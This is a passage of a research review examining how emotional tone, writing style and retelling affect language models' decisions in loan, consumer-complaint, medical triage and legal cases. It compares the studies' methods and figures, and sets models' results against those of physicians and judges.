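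The aligned drift is better evidence. It was close to zero for random steering but exceeded 0.3 for four models when they had to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game. In most other games it was small, and in some it was negative.

When the researchers repeated the test on three Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7, 256 of 378 conditions differed significantly from the unsteered model, so sampling noise alone does not explain the shifts. But this comparison had no random steering, so it cannot show that emotion caused the difference. The results also do not show that an applicant, who controls only the text, could produce the same internal change by writing an angry message.

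### Three tones or three opinions?

Bardol's neutral version of one question is "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version begins "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration", and the negative version calls the claim dubious and asks the model to agree. These prompts express opinions more than emotions, so the test may measure sycophancy.

The answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 rated each of its own answers as an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. With negative wording, 34.6% of answers were rated affirmative, which Bardol calls an "emotional rebound" towards optimism. But an affirmative answer to "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" could also mean "Yes, it is dubious", which would be agreement with the user's scepticism and the opposite of a rebound.

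Bardol's reported figures are also inconsistent. The main table implies 52 affirmative and 13 negative answers, while the text gives 44 and 21. Bardol concludes that tone had almost no effect on answers about sensitive topics, but the table for those topics shows 67% negative answers after negative wording and none after positive wording.

The rise in affirmative answers, from 8 of 52 with neutral wording to 26 of 52 with positive wording, is probably real if the main table is correct. However the neutral and positive answers are paired, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 300 tests. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 tended to agree when a question assumed the answer was yes.

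### Which explanations do the data support?

Emotional wording might affect models less when they have an explicit rule to follow than when they have to use judgment. The larger variation on social questions fits this explanation, and so does the student appeal among Chun and Elkins's borderline cases. But the appeal result was statistically inconclusive, and the social questions have no measured noise floor. The triage cases in *Framing Matters* are evidence against the explanation, because many come from training materials with set urgency categories, yet they had some of the highest flip rates. However, a rule behind the answer key may not help if the prompt doesn't state it, so these cases do not refute the explanation, which remains a reasonable conjecture for now.

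There is better evidence that retelling a case matters more than adding to it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* compares the two directly in an extra experiment on school mathematics, using four models and six emotions. Adding an emotional sentence before the question changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and emotion, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The results from Chun and Elkins also fit this pattern, since their prompts added whole stories but kept the deciding numbers unchanged.

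This evidence does not show that emotion caused the losses. The mathematics experiment had no neutral paraphrase, so the rewriting may have made some questions harder or introduced mistakes. Every model scored lowest on the "surprise" paraphrases, with accuracy between 86.7% and 88.4%, which suggests a fault in that set of questions. The data do support the claim that rewording the facts can change answers, with or without emotion.

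The choice of outcome measure explains part of the disagreement. Changes that cancel out do not show up in accuracy or in decision drift. This can matter a lot, since the same responses in Lin and colleagues' results give a large drift magnitude but a tiny aligned drift.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* also argues that some of the hidden changes are predictable. It trains a small program, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for each question, and the program matched or beat the average result from using one fixed emotion on all five benchmarks. This is weak evidence of predictability, because a program that always chose the single best emotion could also beat the average.

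But the outcome measure doesn't fully explain the different results. Chun and Elkins also reported a flip rate, which was 2.9% in their main experiment, about a tenth of the rate in *Framing Matters*.

The lack of a noise floor explains another part of the difference in results. None of the five studies reports how often answers flip when an identical prompt is run twice, although the paraphrase baseline and the random steering serve a similar purpose. In both cases, the comparison removes much of the apparent effect. Subtracting the paraphrase rate is only a rough correction, because a flip rate can partly hide a real effect. It still leaves about 21 points for value-tinted narration, so noise and ordinary rewording do not account for the whole result. Noise also would not explain the rise in affirmative answers that Bardol found, because random changes should go in both directions about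 equally.

Model size may also matter. *Framing Matters* relies mainly on small models, and Lin and colleagues tested only small ones. In Chun and Elkins's immigration cases, nearly all the drift came from one 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues compared several sizes within the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average drift magnitude fell from 0.373 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.203 in the largest, but only from 0.167 to 0.158 in Qwen3. Random steering showed the same pattern, and they tested no model above 4 billion parameters in either family. *Framing Matters* also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the printed figures for it are unusable. Whether model size explains the disagreement between the studies is therefore still conjecture.

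To separate these explanations, researchers would need to use the same cases and models throughout. Half the prompts would state an exact rule and half would leave room for judgment. Within each half, some prompts would add an emotional passage to the case and others would retell the whole case in emotional terms. Researchers would also need to pair each version with a neutral counterpart, run each prompt repeatedly, and report both drift and flip rate. None of the five studies does all of this.

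### What this means for generalisation

A result from one English test can fail to transfer to another even when neither uses translated prompts or real files, so comparisons across languages are easy to misread. Suppose a Spanish version of FRAGILE produced a flip rate of 15%. Models would look much more sensitive in Spanish compared with Chun and Elkins's 2.9%, but less sensitive compared with FRAGILE's own 28% in English. Only the second comparison uses the same method, and even that would need the same models and a Spanish paraphrase baseline. Comparisons of polite and rude prompts across languages need the same care.

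An organisation also has to choose the English test that most resembles its own work. Chun and Elkins's design resembles the work of a lender that checks a credit score in a separate field. But in a complaints office, customers tell the whole story in their own words and choose which facts to stress, so the effect of retelling a case is more relevant than the effect of adding a sentence to it. The English evidence on retelling is much less reassuring.

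## What happens when the cases are real consumer complaints?

The English tests so far suggest that retelling a case changes a model's decision more than adding an emotional passage to it. But those tests mostly used cases that were invented or taken from benchmarks, and a real complaint seldom comes with a rule as clear as a minimum credit score. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested retelling on customers' complaints about US financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, and three decision systems then chose a remedy for each version.

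On average, style barely changed how often a system awarded money. But in 2.6% to 6.3% of the pairs Priest compared, one version of a complaint received money and the other did not. The styles imitate social groups, such as older or less educated writers, so the study does not isolate emotional appeals. It is still relevant because it starts from real complaints and has controls that most of the tests on invented cases lack.

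### Where the complaints come from

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, takes complaints about products such as mortgages, credit cards and credit reports, and firms have to respond. If the customer agrees, the agency removes personal details and adds the complaint to a public database. Each record shows whether the firm paid money, offered another remedy or only gave an explanation. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023) argues that people probably write these complaints more carefully than online reviews, because a complaint is an official document.

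The database largely removes the privacy obstacle to using real material, but it does not supply correct answers, because a payment does not prove that the firm owed the customer money. The payment rate also depends on the sample. Priest's prompt gives a rate of 2.6% of complaints, while *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reports about 15% in its own data. Priest's systems awarded money in 8.6% to 11.4% of versions in the main comparison, so they did not just copy the rate in the prompt, but a different figure there might well have changed the results.

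Some recent complaints, though real, may also not be entirely in the consumer's own words. Shin and colleagues ran a detection tool over more than 1.1 million complaints and found that the share probably written with AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024.

### How the test works

The 36 styles combine two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Sociolinguists call a design like this, in which the content stays fixed and only the apparent speaker changes, a matched-guise design. For example, the invented sentences "they hit me with a $35 fee when my deposit already went thru" and "the bank assessed a $35 fee although my deposit had cleared" make the same allegation in different social styles.

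GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 complaints in all 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact, producing 72,000 texts in total. Each model then chose a remedy for its own rewrites: no action, a non-monetary correction or money. The third system, a commercial model called Jev, judged both sets. Jev gives a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer, so Priest chose a cut-off that made Jev award money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

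The systems must judge whether the bank made an error and whether the customer lost money as a result, but they are given only the customer's description of events. A complaints handler at a bank could look up the transaction.

Priest first explored the method on 2,000 other complaints, then registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on the 1,000 held-out complaints. The hypotheses therefore could not be chosen to fit those results. Priest calculated the gaps in payment rates, the flip rates and the variance shares below after seeing the main results, so they lack this protection. This is less worrying because they are estimates of size more than tests of a prediction.

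### Small gaps between groups, larger differences between letters

Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. Priest had registered 12 such comparisons for Jev, and 9 held up. Whether the writer sounded urban or rural made no detectable difference.

On the held-out complaints, no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded 0.5 percentage points. In the largest, GPT-4o-mini awarded money more often to college-educated styles than to high-school styles, by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83), or about five extra payments per thousand complaints. Because payments are rare, high-school styles received about 5% fewer of them. With the 2,000 exploratory complaints included, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high- and low-status styles was 0.84 points, and the upper end of its interval was 1.11. The gaps are small, but the 0.5-point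 limit may not hold exactly outside the held-out sample.

These group gaps resemble decision drift, while the instability of individual decisions is a flip rate. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a second version of a successful complaint receives nothing. This chance is (*f* / 2) / *r*, where *r* is the share of versions that receive money and *f* is the share of pairs that disagree.

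| Decision system | Versions awarded money | Pairs with different monetary decisions | Chance that a successful complaint fails in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The 3.8% flip rate is low mainly because most complaints receive no money in any style. A complaint that won money from GPT-4o-mini had about a one-in-five chance of getting nothing if written in another style. The same calculation for Chun and Elkins's main experiment gives roughly 4%. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison can't show why the complaints were less stable, but it fits the idea that wording matters more when the whole text changes and the decision needs judgment.

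Across all 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini's decision on money was inconsistent for 14.6% of complaints and GPT-5-mini's for 22.9%. An audit that reported only group gaps would miss this inconsistency. It could even give erratic models better results. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests the fairness of models on court cases, found that more random output was less consistent but could also be less biased.

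Some of the instability is probably ordinary noise. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini the same texts again two days later, 2.8% of its remedies changed, even though the temperature was 0. Jev's most likely remedy changed in 2.5% of repeat runs. These figures cover changes between any of the three remedies, so they can't be subtracted from flip rates that cover only changes involving money. Priest gives no repeat-run figure for GPT-5-mini, the least stable system.

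### Which part of the rewriting matters?

Priest also measured how much each source contributes to the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money, after excluding differences between complaints. The calculation uses 432 scores for each complaint, one for each combination of 36 styles, two rewriting models and six orders of the answer options.

| Source of variation within a complaint | Share |
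|---|---|
| Effects of social style that appear in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrites | 47% |
| Effects specific to one style of one complaint as one model wrote it | 39% |
| Order of the options and repeat-run noise | 12% |

The 1.6% is the part that replicated when a second model did the rewriting. The full effect of style could be larger, because the 39% could include style effects that only one of the rewriting models produced. But most of the 39% probably comes from the accidental wording of each paraphrase, since Jev's probabilities differed almost as much between two rewrites in the same social style, one from each model, as between two in different styles.

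The 47% matters for tests of emotion because changing the rewriting model tended to shift all 36 versions of a complaint together. If a researcher compares a customer's original letter with a model's emotional rewrite, any such shift will look like an effect of emotion. Having the same model write both the emotional version and the neutral control would remove the shared part of the shift.

### How much more do facts matter?

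Priest changed the facts in 200 of the complaints as positive controls. One edit added a documented bank error with a specific loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second, so its small gaps between groups do not come from a general failure to respond to the text.

Priest summarises this by saying that facts mattered 49 to 387 times more than style. The ratio is the effect of the two edits divided by the system's largest group gap, both measured on a scale where no action is 0 and money is 2. For GPT-4o-mini, it is 1.58 / 0.032, or about 49. The ratio of 387 is for GPT-5-mini, and it is inflated because that system's largest group gap was close to zero. Chun and Elkins's hundredfold claim is inflated in the same way. GPT-5-mini was also the system whose decisions changed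 most often between styles, so the ratio is a poor guide to how stable a system is for one customer.

A comparison with the flip rate is more informative. The two edits must have changed at least 91.5% of GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions, at least 24 times the 3.8% changed by a different style. But the edits changed the facts blatantly, whereas multiplying every dollar amount by ten raised the GPT models' payment rates by only 6 to 12 points. The edits were also claims in the customer's own text that the models could not check. A bank might reasonably worry about a system that pays out so readily when a customer just mentions a supporting document.

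### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

Rewriting a complaint might change which remedy is reasonable, for example by turning "I think they charged me twice" into "they charged me twice". To check for such changes, Priest had two outside models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare all 36 versions of each of 40 complaints with the original.

Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. They usually flagged different texts, and only 1.8% of rewrites were flagged by both. Their agreement score was 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Both had caught at least 98% of the deliberate fact edits, but those were far easier to spot than a slight change in certainty. No human annotators checked either model's judgments.

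Removing every flagged rewrite and every rewrite that changed a dollar amount lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on these complaints only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%, though Jev's estimate is uncertain enough that the true fall could be much larger. Altered facts therefore don't seem to explain most of the instability in these two systems. But the audit covered only GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. The 6.3% flip rate for GPT-5-mini comes from unaudited texts, and some of the 47% attributed to the rewriting model could reflect facts that one model changed and the other kept.

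### Can one standard style remove the effect?

As a remedy, Priest proposed having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in plain, polite, chronological English before the decision. On 500 complaints, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, while the system stayed 99% as responsive to the edits to the facts.

Those reductions are measured on the scale from 0 to 2. The status gap in actual payments fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 points, although the remaining gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. A smaller repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the main reductions. For Jev, the standard style reversed two gaps, so younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

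Priest also found that rewriting complaints in a standard style did not clearly reduce the differences in results between versions of the same complaint, probably because the rewrite is one more paraphrase with its own accidents of wording. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

Standardised complaints were also less emotional. This may suit a system meant to ignore tone, but it can hide distress that signals a customer is vulnerable. Priest notes that some regulators expect firms to recognise such vulnerability, and therefore recommends keeping the original letter for the record and for human review.

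### What can the study say about emotion?

Jev scored each rewrite on 19 features, including politeness, rudeness and emotional intensity, and a separate word-based tool measured the strength of its sentiment. Priest then estimated how much of GPT-4o-mini's group gaps these features could account for. Delivery features accounted for 0.014 of the 0.032 education gap, organisation for 0.010 and content for 0.002.

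Emotional intensity belongs to the delivery group, along with vocabulary, grammar, formality and several other features. These features tend to change together, and Priest warns that the method cannot reliably separate them, so emotion could account for much of the 0.014 or none of it. The rewrites also did not vary emotion very systematically. In the 500 complaints used for standardisation, social style explained 17% of the variation in emotional intensity between versions, compared with 72% of the variation in vocabulary.

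The original complaints already contained the customer's anger or fear, and each rewrite kept an unknown amount of it. A direct test would need a calmer and a more emotional version of each complaint in the same social style. The study also covers only English, and Priest did not examine how people write in English as a second language.

### Do firms respond to presentation too?

A model rewrote Priest's texts in stylised voices, so the effects could be larger or smaller for real writers. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) come closer to real use by analysing complaints as customers sent them and how firms responded. They estimate that using a language model to write a complaint raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

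People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the estimate relies on local differences in internet access and English proficiency. It is sound only if these differences affected outcomes through AI use alone. The 2023 version tested this assumption on complaints from before ChatGPT. The results supported it for English proficiency but were less clear for internet access.

The same version reports an experiment in which ChatGPT polished 20 real complaints without changing their content. Participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation on a scale from 1 to 7, and polishing raised the rating by 0.31. That is more than half the 0.55-point difference that a pilot with other complaints found between those that had won money and those that had won nothing.

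The difference between 6.9 points for firms and 0.5 for models does not show that firms are more easily swayed. Shin and colleagues count non-monetary relief as success, compare AI-assisted with unassisted writing rather than one social style with another, and do not isolate the effect of emotion. Still, their results make it harder to treat sensitivity to presentation as a fault unique to language models.

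### Other financial, administrative and legal records

Outside medicine, where researchers have worked with patient messages, few tests vary the emotion in real institutional records. A limited search on asylum, court, benefits and loan decisions found only one experiment that varied sympathy in material based on a real case. It did not cover mortgage files, ombudsman decisions, victim statements or letters of remorse, so other tests may exist.

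In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o four versions of an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The material comes from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, even when prompts explicitly asked it to consider sympathy. The 31 US federal judges in the original experiment showed the opposite pattern, while law students resembled the model.

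The result agrees with Chun and Elkins's and comes from more realistic material, but it covers only one case and one model. The human comparison is imprecise because the 31 judges were spread over four versions. A sympathetic description of a defendant also differs from a plea in the defendant's own words.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026) tests such pleas directly, but on 500 criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a lawyer reviewed. Wu chose not to use real judgments because judges write them after the verdict and leave out the uncertainty of the trial. Twenty models played jurors and reached verdicts with and without an emotional statement from the defendant.

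The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, but no model's average moved by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 15. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. The statements also contained defences, such as fear of an attacker, and Wu compares verdicts with a statement to verdicts without one, so the changes reflect both emotion and argument. Wu doesn't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run again, either.

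Several other studies are relevant, though they did not vary emotion on purpose. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a loan application in casual English and approved a formal version for the same amount. The formal version also gave a more sympathetic reason, a much-needed break with family, whereas the casual applicant wanted to "have some great times" on holiday. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) asked 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and varied the identity that the user's language suggested.

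*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used profiles of invented immigrants. GPT-4 was 15.6 points more likely to accept someone fleeing persecution than someone joining family, and people showed a similar preference of 11.6 points. Persecution is a recognised ground for protection, so this preference doesn't show whether a more distressing account of the same facts would have changed the decision.

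## Do models react to emotional tone more than professionals who judge the same cases?

Chun and Elkins compared models with people only indirectly, using human studies of other tasks. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them directly by giving ten physicians and five models the same cases. They concluded that the models were more sensitive to tone than the physicians.

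Most of the models lost more accuracy than the physicians when a patient's message was reworded. But much of that loss probably comes from rewording in general, and the scoring makes it hard to tell how sensitive the physicians were. In a legal experiment that also used GPT-4o, sympathy affected the professionals but not the model.

### Which cases are real?

The benchmark has 1,954 cases from four sources. With up to four rewrites of each case, that makes 6,232 scenarios. The physicians and models answer three yes-or-no triage questions about each scenario: whether the patient can manage at home, should be seen in person, and needs a test, referral or other medical resource.

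Only two of the sources have tone rewrites. AskDocs contains real posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions. OncQA pairs GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients' records with messages to the care team. *Sense and Sensitivity* describes these messages as patient-authored, but an earlier paper from the same group calls OncQA synthetic, so only AskDocs can safely count as real patient writing. AskDocs users are writing to strangers on a public forum, though, and may write differently to their own clinic.

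Physicians judged the tone rewrites of 165 AskDocs posts and 58 OncQA cases, so the comparison on tone covers only 223 of the 1,954 cases. The appendix reports the two sources separately.

The physicians had 12 years of experience on average, and seven of the ten were from the United States. Three of them read each version of a case, and none read two versions of the same case. Their majority answer on the original version counted as correct for all versions. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer was compared with the physicians'.

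### What the rewrites change

GPT-4o wrote the tone rewrites, with instructions to add no more than one or two emphatic or hedging words per sentence. One example starts from a post by someone whose arms ache when they sneeze:

| Version | Changed wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" and later "Should I be worried?!" |
| Colorful | "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" |
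| Uncertain | "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" |

These changes are much milder than a hardship story. The colorful version adds one word, and the uncertain version arguably sounds calmer than the original because it loses the exclamation mark. Results from such small changes of style can't show how physicians or models would respond to a desperate plea.

Small changes in wording can still affect the medical content. In another case, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", which could describe a milder symptom. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and a medical resource, while most physicians recommended both with either wording. Hedging had the opposite effect on a post about stomach pain, and all five models began to recommend a medical resource that the physicians thought unnecessary.

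### A ten-point fall

On the original cases from all four sources, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Only two of the sources have tone rewrites. On those two, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points under colorful tone, from about 90% to 80%.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three decisions. The gender swap, another of the benchmark's rewrites, changes male patients to female and female patients to male.

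| | AskDocs, original accuracy | AskDocs, gender swap | AskDocs, uncertain | AskDocs, colorful | OncQA, colorful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | −4.4 | −2.9 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | −5.4 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | −7.9 | −7.3 | −5.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | −13.2 | −13.3 | −14.4 | −19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | −15.3 | −11.8 | −12.0 | −16.0 |
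| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | +0.8 | −1.6 | −5.3 | +1.6 |

GPT-4o lost about twice as much accuracy as the physicians under colorful tone, on both the real posts and OncQA. Llama lost about as much as the physicians, so it would be wrong to say that models in general are more sensitive to this kind of tone than physicians. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

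The study has no plain paraphrase as a control, and the authors report no noise floor. The gender swap is the closest substitute because it rewrites the post without aiming to change its tone, and the authors excluded cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant. But a model may still respond to gender itself.

On the real posts, the gender swap alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than half as much as colorful tone did. The two drops were nearly equal for Qwen, and the gender swap caused the larger drop for Llama and DeepSeek. These three models seem sensitive to almost any rewriting.

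GPT-4o lost 4.7 more points from colorful tone than from the gender swap, while the physicians lost 0.6 more. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-4o reacts to tone itself more than physicians do, but with only 165 posts, a gap of about four points could easily be due to chance.

### How the scoring treats the physicians

On the original cases, the three physicians being scored also set the correct answer by majority vote, and GPT-4o had no vote. At least two of the physicians were therefore counted as right on every case by definition, so their 90.5% does not measure how often they were medically right.

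The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If two physicians agree on a share *A* of judgments, each physician must match the majority of three on an average share of (1 + *A*) / 2. Gourabathina and colleagues report 92.7% agreement on the original cases, which implies an accuracy of 96.4%, not the reported 90.5%. Unless this discrepancy can be explained, GPT-4o's small lead over the physicians should not be taken seriously.

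The three physicians who judged the original version of a case also set its correct answer, but different physicians judged the rewrite. Part of the physicians' five-point fall would therefore probably have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. This makes physicians look more sensitive to tone than they are, which biases the comparison against the paper's conclusion that models react more.

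Comparing only the rewritten cases is fairer, because neither the new physicians nor the models helped set the answer. Under colorful tone, the new physicians' majority agreed with the original majority on 82.5% of judgments, according to the case counts in the appendix. Llama and GPT-4o agreed with it about as often, at 82.4% and 79.9%, while the other three models agreed with it on between 62% and 71%.

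The comparison lacks a baseline rate of agreement between two groups of physicians who both read the original text. If that rate is 90%, colorful tone lowered the physicians' agreement by 7.5 points, but if it is 83%, tone had almost no effect.

### Cases on which the physicians' advice stayed the same

A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, in which case a model would be right to change its answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. This removed between 9.4% and 26.5% of the tone cases, depending on the decision and the type of tone.

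Their main result averages all four rewrites, two of which concern gender. The separate tone figures below are calculated from the appendix.

| | All four rewrites | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |

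The case selection makes it nearly inevitable that the physicians look almost perfectly stable here. The analysis keeps a case only if most physicians gave the same answer to both versions, so at least two of the three must be correct on each version. If it instead kept only the cases where GPT-4o's majority answer stayed the same, GPT-4o's change would be exactly zero, and the physicians would probably look less stable than the model.

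The analysis is more useful as a check on the rewrites. GPT-4o's accuracy loss under colorful tone shrinks from 10.1 to 5.4 points, which suggests that unclear cases or altered facts account for about half of the loss. Qwen and DeepSeek still lose a lot of accuracy, so their results are hard to attribute to changed facts. The authors acknowledge, however, that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

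They also call the remaining loss a "conservative lower bound" on sensitivity to surface wording, which is too strong a claim without a noise floor. A better design would have six physicians read each version, with three readings used to select the stable cases and the other three to measure the physicians' accuracy on them.

### Earlier work by the same group

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models, including GPT-4, on AskDocs and OncQA. It measured the noise floor but had no physicians judge the rewrites.

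Colorful rewriting changed the advice on managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than a repeat run did. The increase was 6.4 points for extra blank spaces and 5.4 for capital letters, so changes with no emotional content had up to half the effect. An automated tool also rated the colorful texts as slightly less negative than the originals, another reason to doubt that this kind of rewriting represents distress.

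The errors also went in different directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, rewriting often led models to recommend less care, but overall accuracy did not change. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, accuracy fell after rewriting, and models often recommended more unnecessary care. This difference makes it hard to predict whether a more expressive message would help or harm a particular patient. It does not show a trend over time, because the two studies used different models and different correct answers.

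*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) was the group's first study to compare models with people on the same cases. It compared four models with 36 medical students and found the models more sensitive to style. But that conclusion relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewrite. A model that gives nearly the same answer across all cases scores low on this measure, even if rewriting a message never changes its answer.

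A model that answers yes to 1% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of only 0.056. A student who answers yes to 40% of both versions but changes 20% of the answers scores 0.178, and so looks more stable despite being much less consistent. The models in the study almost never answered yes to managing at home and almost always answered yes to extra resources, so the measure was badly suited to them.

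The students reacted more than the models to a change of format. When they read a model-written summary instead of the original case, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

### Judges and a sympathetic defendant

Posner and Saran also gave the same war crimes appeal to professionals and a model, but found the opposite result. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges but not GPT-4o. With only 31 judges, about half of whom would have read each portrayal of the defendant, the experiment could detect only a very large effect on judges. If a typical judge was about equally likely to rule either way, sympathy would have to change the rate of favourable decisions by roughly 35 percentage points before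 chance became an unlikely explanation.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared five newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with published human results. The researchers altered the cases from the earlier studies, so the models and people did not judge identical material. Prestige influenced the models less than it influenced people, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as more moral because they have been wronged. This suggests that resistance to sympathy for a defendant may not extend to sympathy for a victim.

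*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. This is only weak evidence of how models react to emotion, because if most judges responded to a plea in the same way, a model that ignored the plea could end up further from the average.

### Why might the medical and legal results differ?

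Both main studies tested GPT-4o, so a difference between model families does not explain the disagreement. The studies may disagree because they changed the text in different ways. The medical rewrites altered patients' descriptions of their symptoms, while the legal experiment changed how the defendant was portrayed. Retelling the whole case affected individual decisions in the consumer complaints too.

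The legal case also gave GPT-4o a precedent to follow. In the medical study, the questions were as broad as whether a patient should be seen in person, and the prompt gave no clinical rule. Both results fit the conjecture that an explicit rule keeps emotional wording from changing models' answers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

The professionals' roles may also matter. A physician deciding whether someone needs a test has good reason to ignore the writing style. A judge may see mercy as part of the job, even if the law gives sympathy no formal role. A newspaper column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' response could reflect either human fallibility or superior wisdom. A model that is less sensitive to emotional tone than a professional is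 therefore not necessarily better.

Finally, *Sense and Sensitivity* counts every departure from the physicians' original majority as an error, whichever way the answer changes. The legal experiment tests whether sympathy pushes decisions in one direction, so it would miss changes that cancelled each other out.

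## Can emotion be separated from evidence in real case files?

When a loan test fixes the credit score and the approval threshold, a hardship story has no bearing on the correct answer, so any change it causes is an error. In real files, emotion is usually harder to separate from evidence. Someone who writes a desperate letter to a lender may well have lost a job or fallen behind on bills, and a patient who sounds frightened may have worse symptoms than one who sounds calm. A model that reacts to such a message could be responding to the emotion, to the circumstances behind it, or to both. Researchers can measure the effect of emotion by varying it independently of those circumstances, but this makes the test less like the work it is meant to inform.

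### Brunswik's objection to controlled experiments

Brunswik (1956) described this conflict in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*. In the standard experiment, which he called systematic design, the researcher varies one thing and holds everything else constant. He objected that this "artificial untying" of variables destroys relationships that exist outside the laboratory. In one experiment, people judged the personalities of soldiers who all wore the same clothes and held the same posture. Dress and personality are very likely related in ordinary life, but the judges could not use that relationship.

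Brunswik's alternative, representative design, samples situations the way researchers already sample people. Ideally, the researcher draws cases at random from the setting of interest and keeps their features in the combinations that occur there. To study how people judge size, Brunswik had an assistant stop a student during her daily routine and ask how large the object in front of her was. Across 93 situations, her estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true sizes on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was this high in large part because the objects varied enormously in size, even though some of her estimates were wrong by a factor of three or four.

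Brunswik admitted that the study took an "almost inordinate amount of working time". In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) expected such practical objections to fade as researchers became able to replay real material on screens. These objections have largely faded for language models, because a stored complaint is already in a form the model can process. The remaining difficulty is getting permission to use it.

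Hammond also explains what Brunswik meant by psychology's "double standard". Researchers would recruit hundreds of people to judge someone's character, show them a single person to judge, and then draw conclusions about how people judge others in general. Chun and Elkins's main experiment has a similar imbalance, with thousands of answers about nine cases. Hammond's rule is that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a pattern found in nine loan and triage cases may well hold in a tenth. But researchers have to give reasons for expecting it to hold, other than the large number of answers.

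### What "ecological validity" first meant

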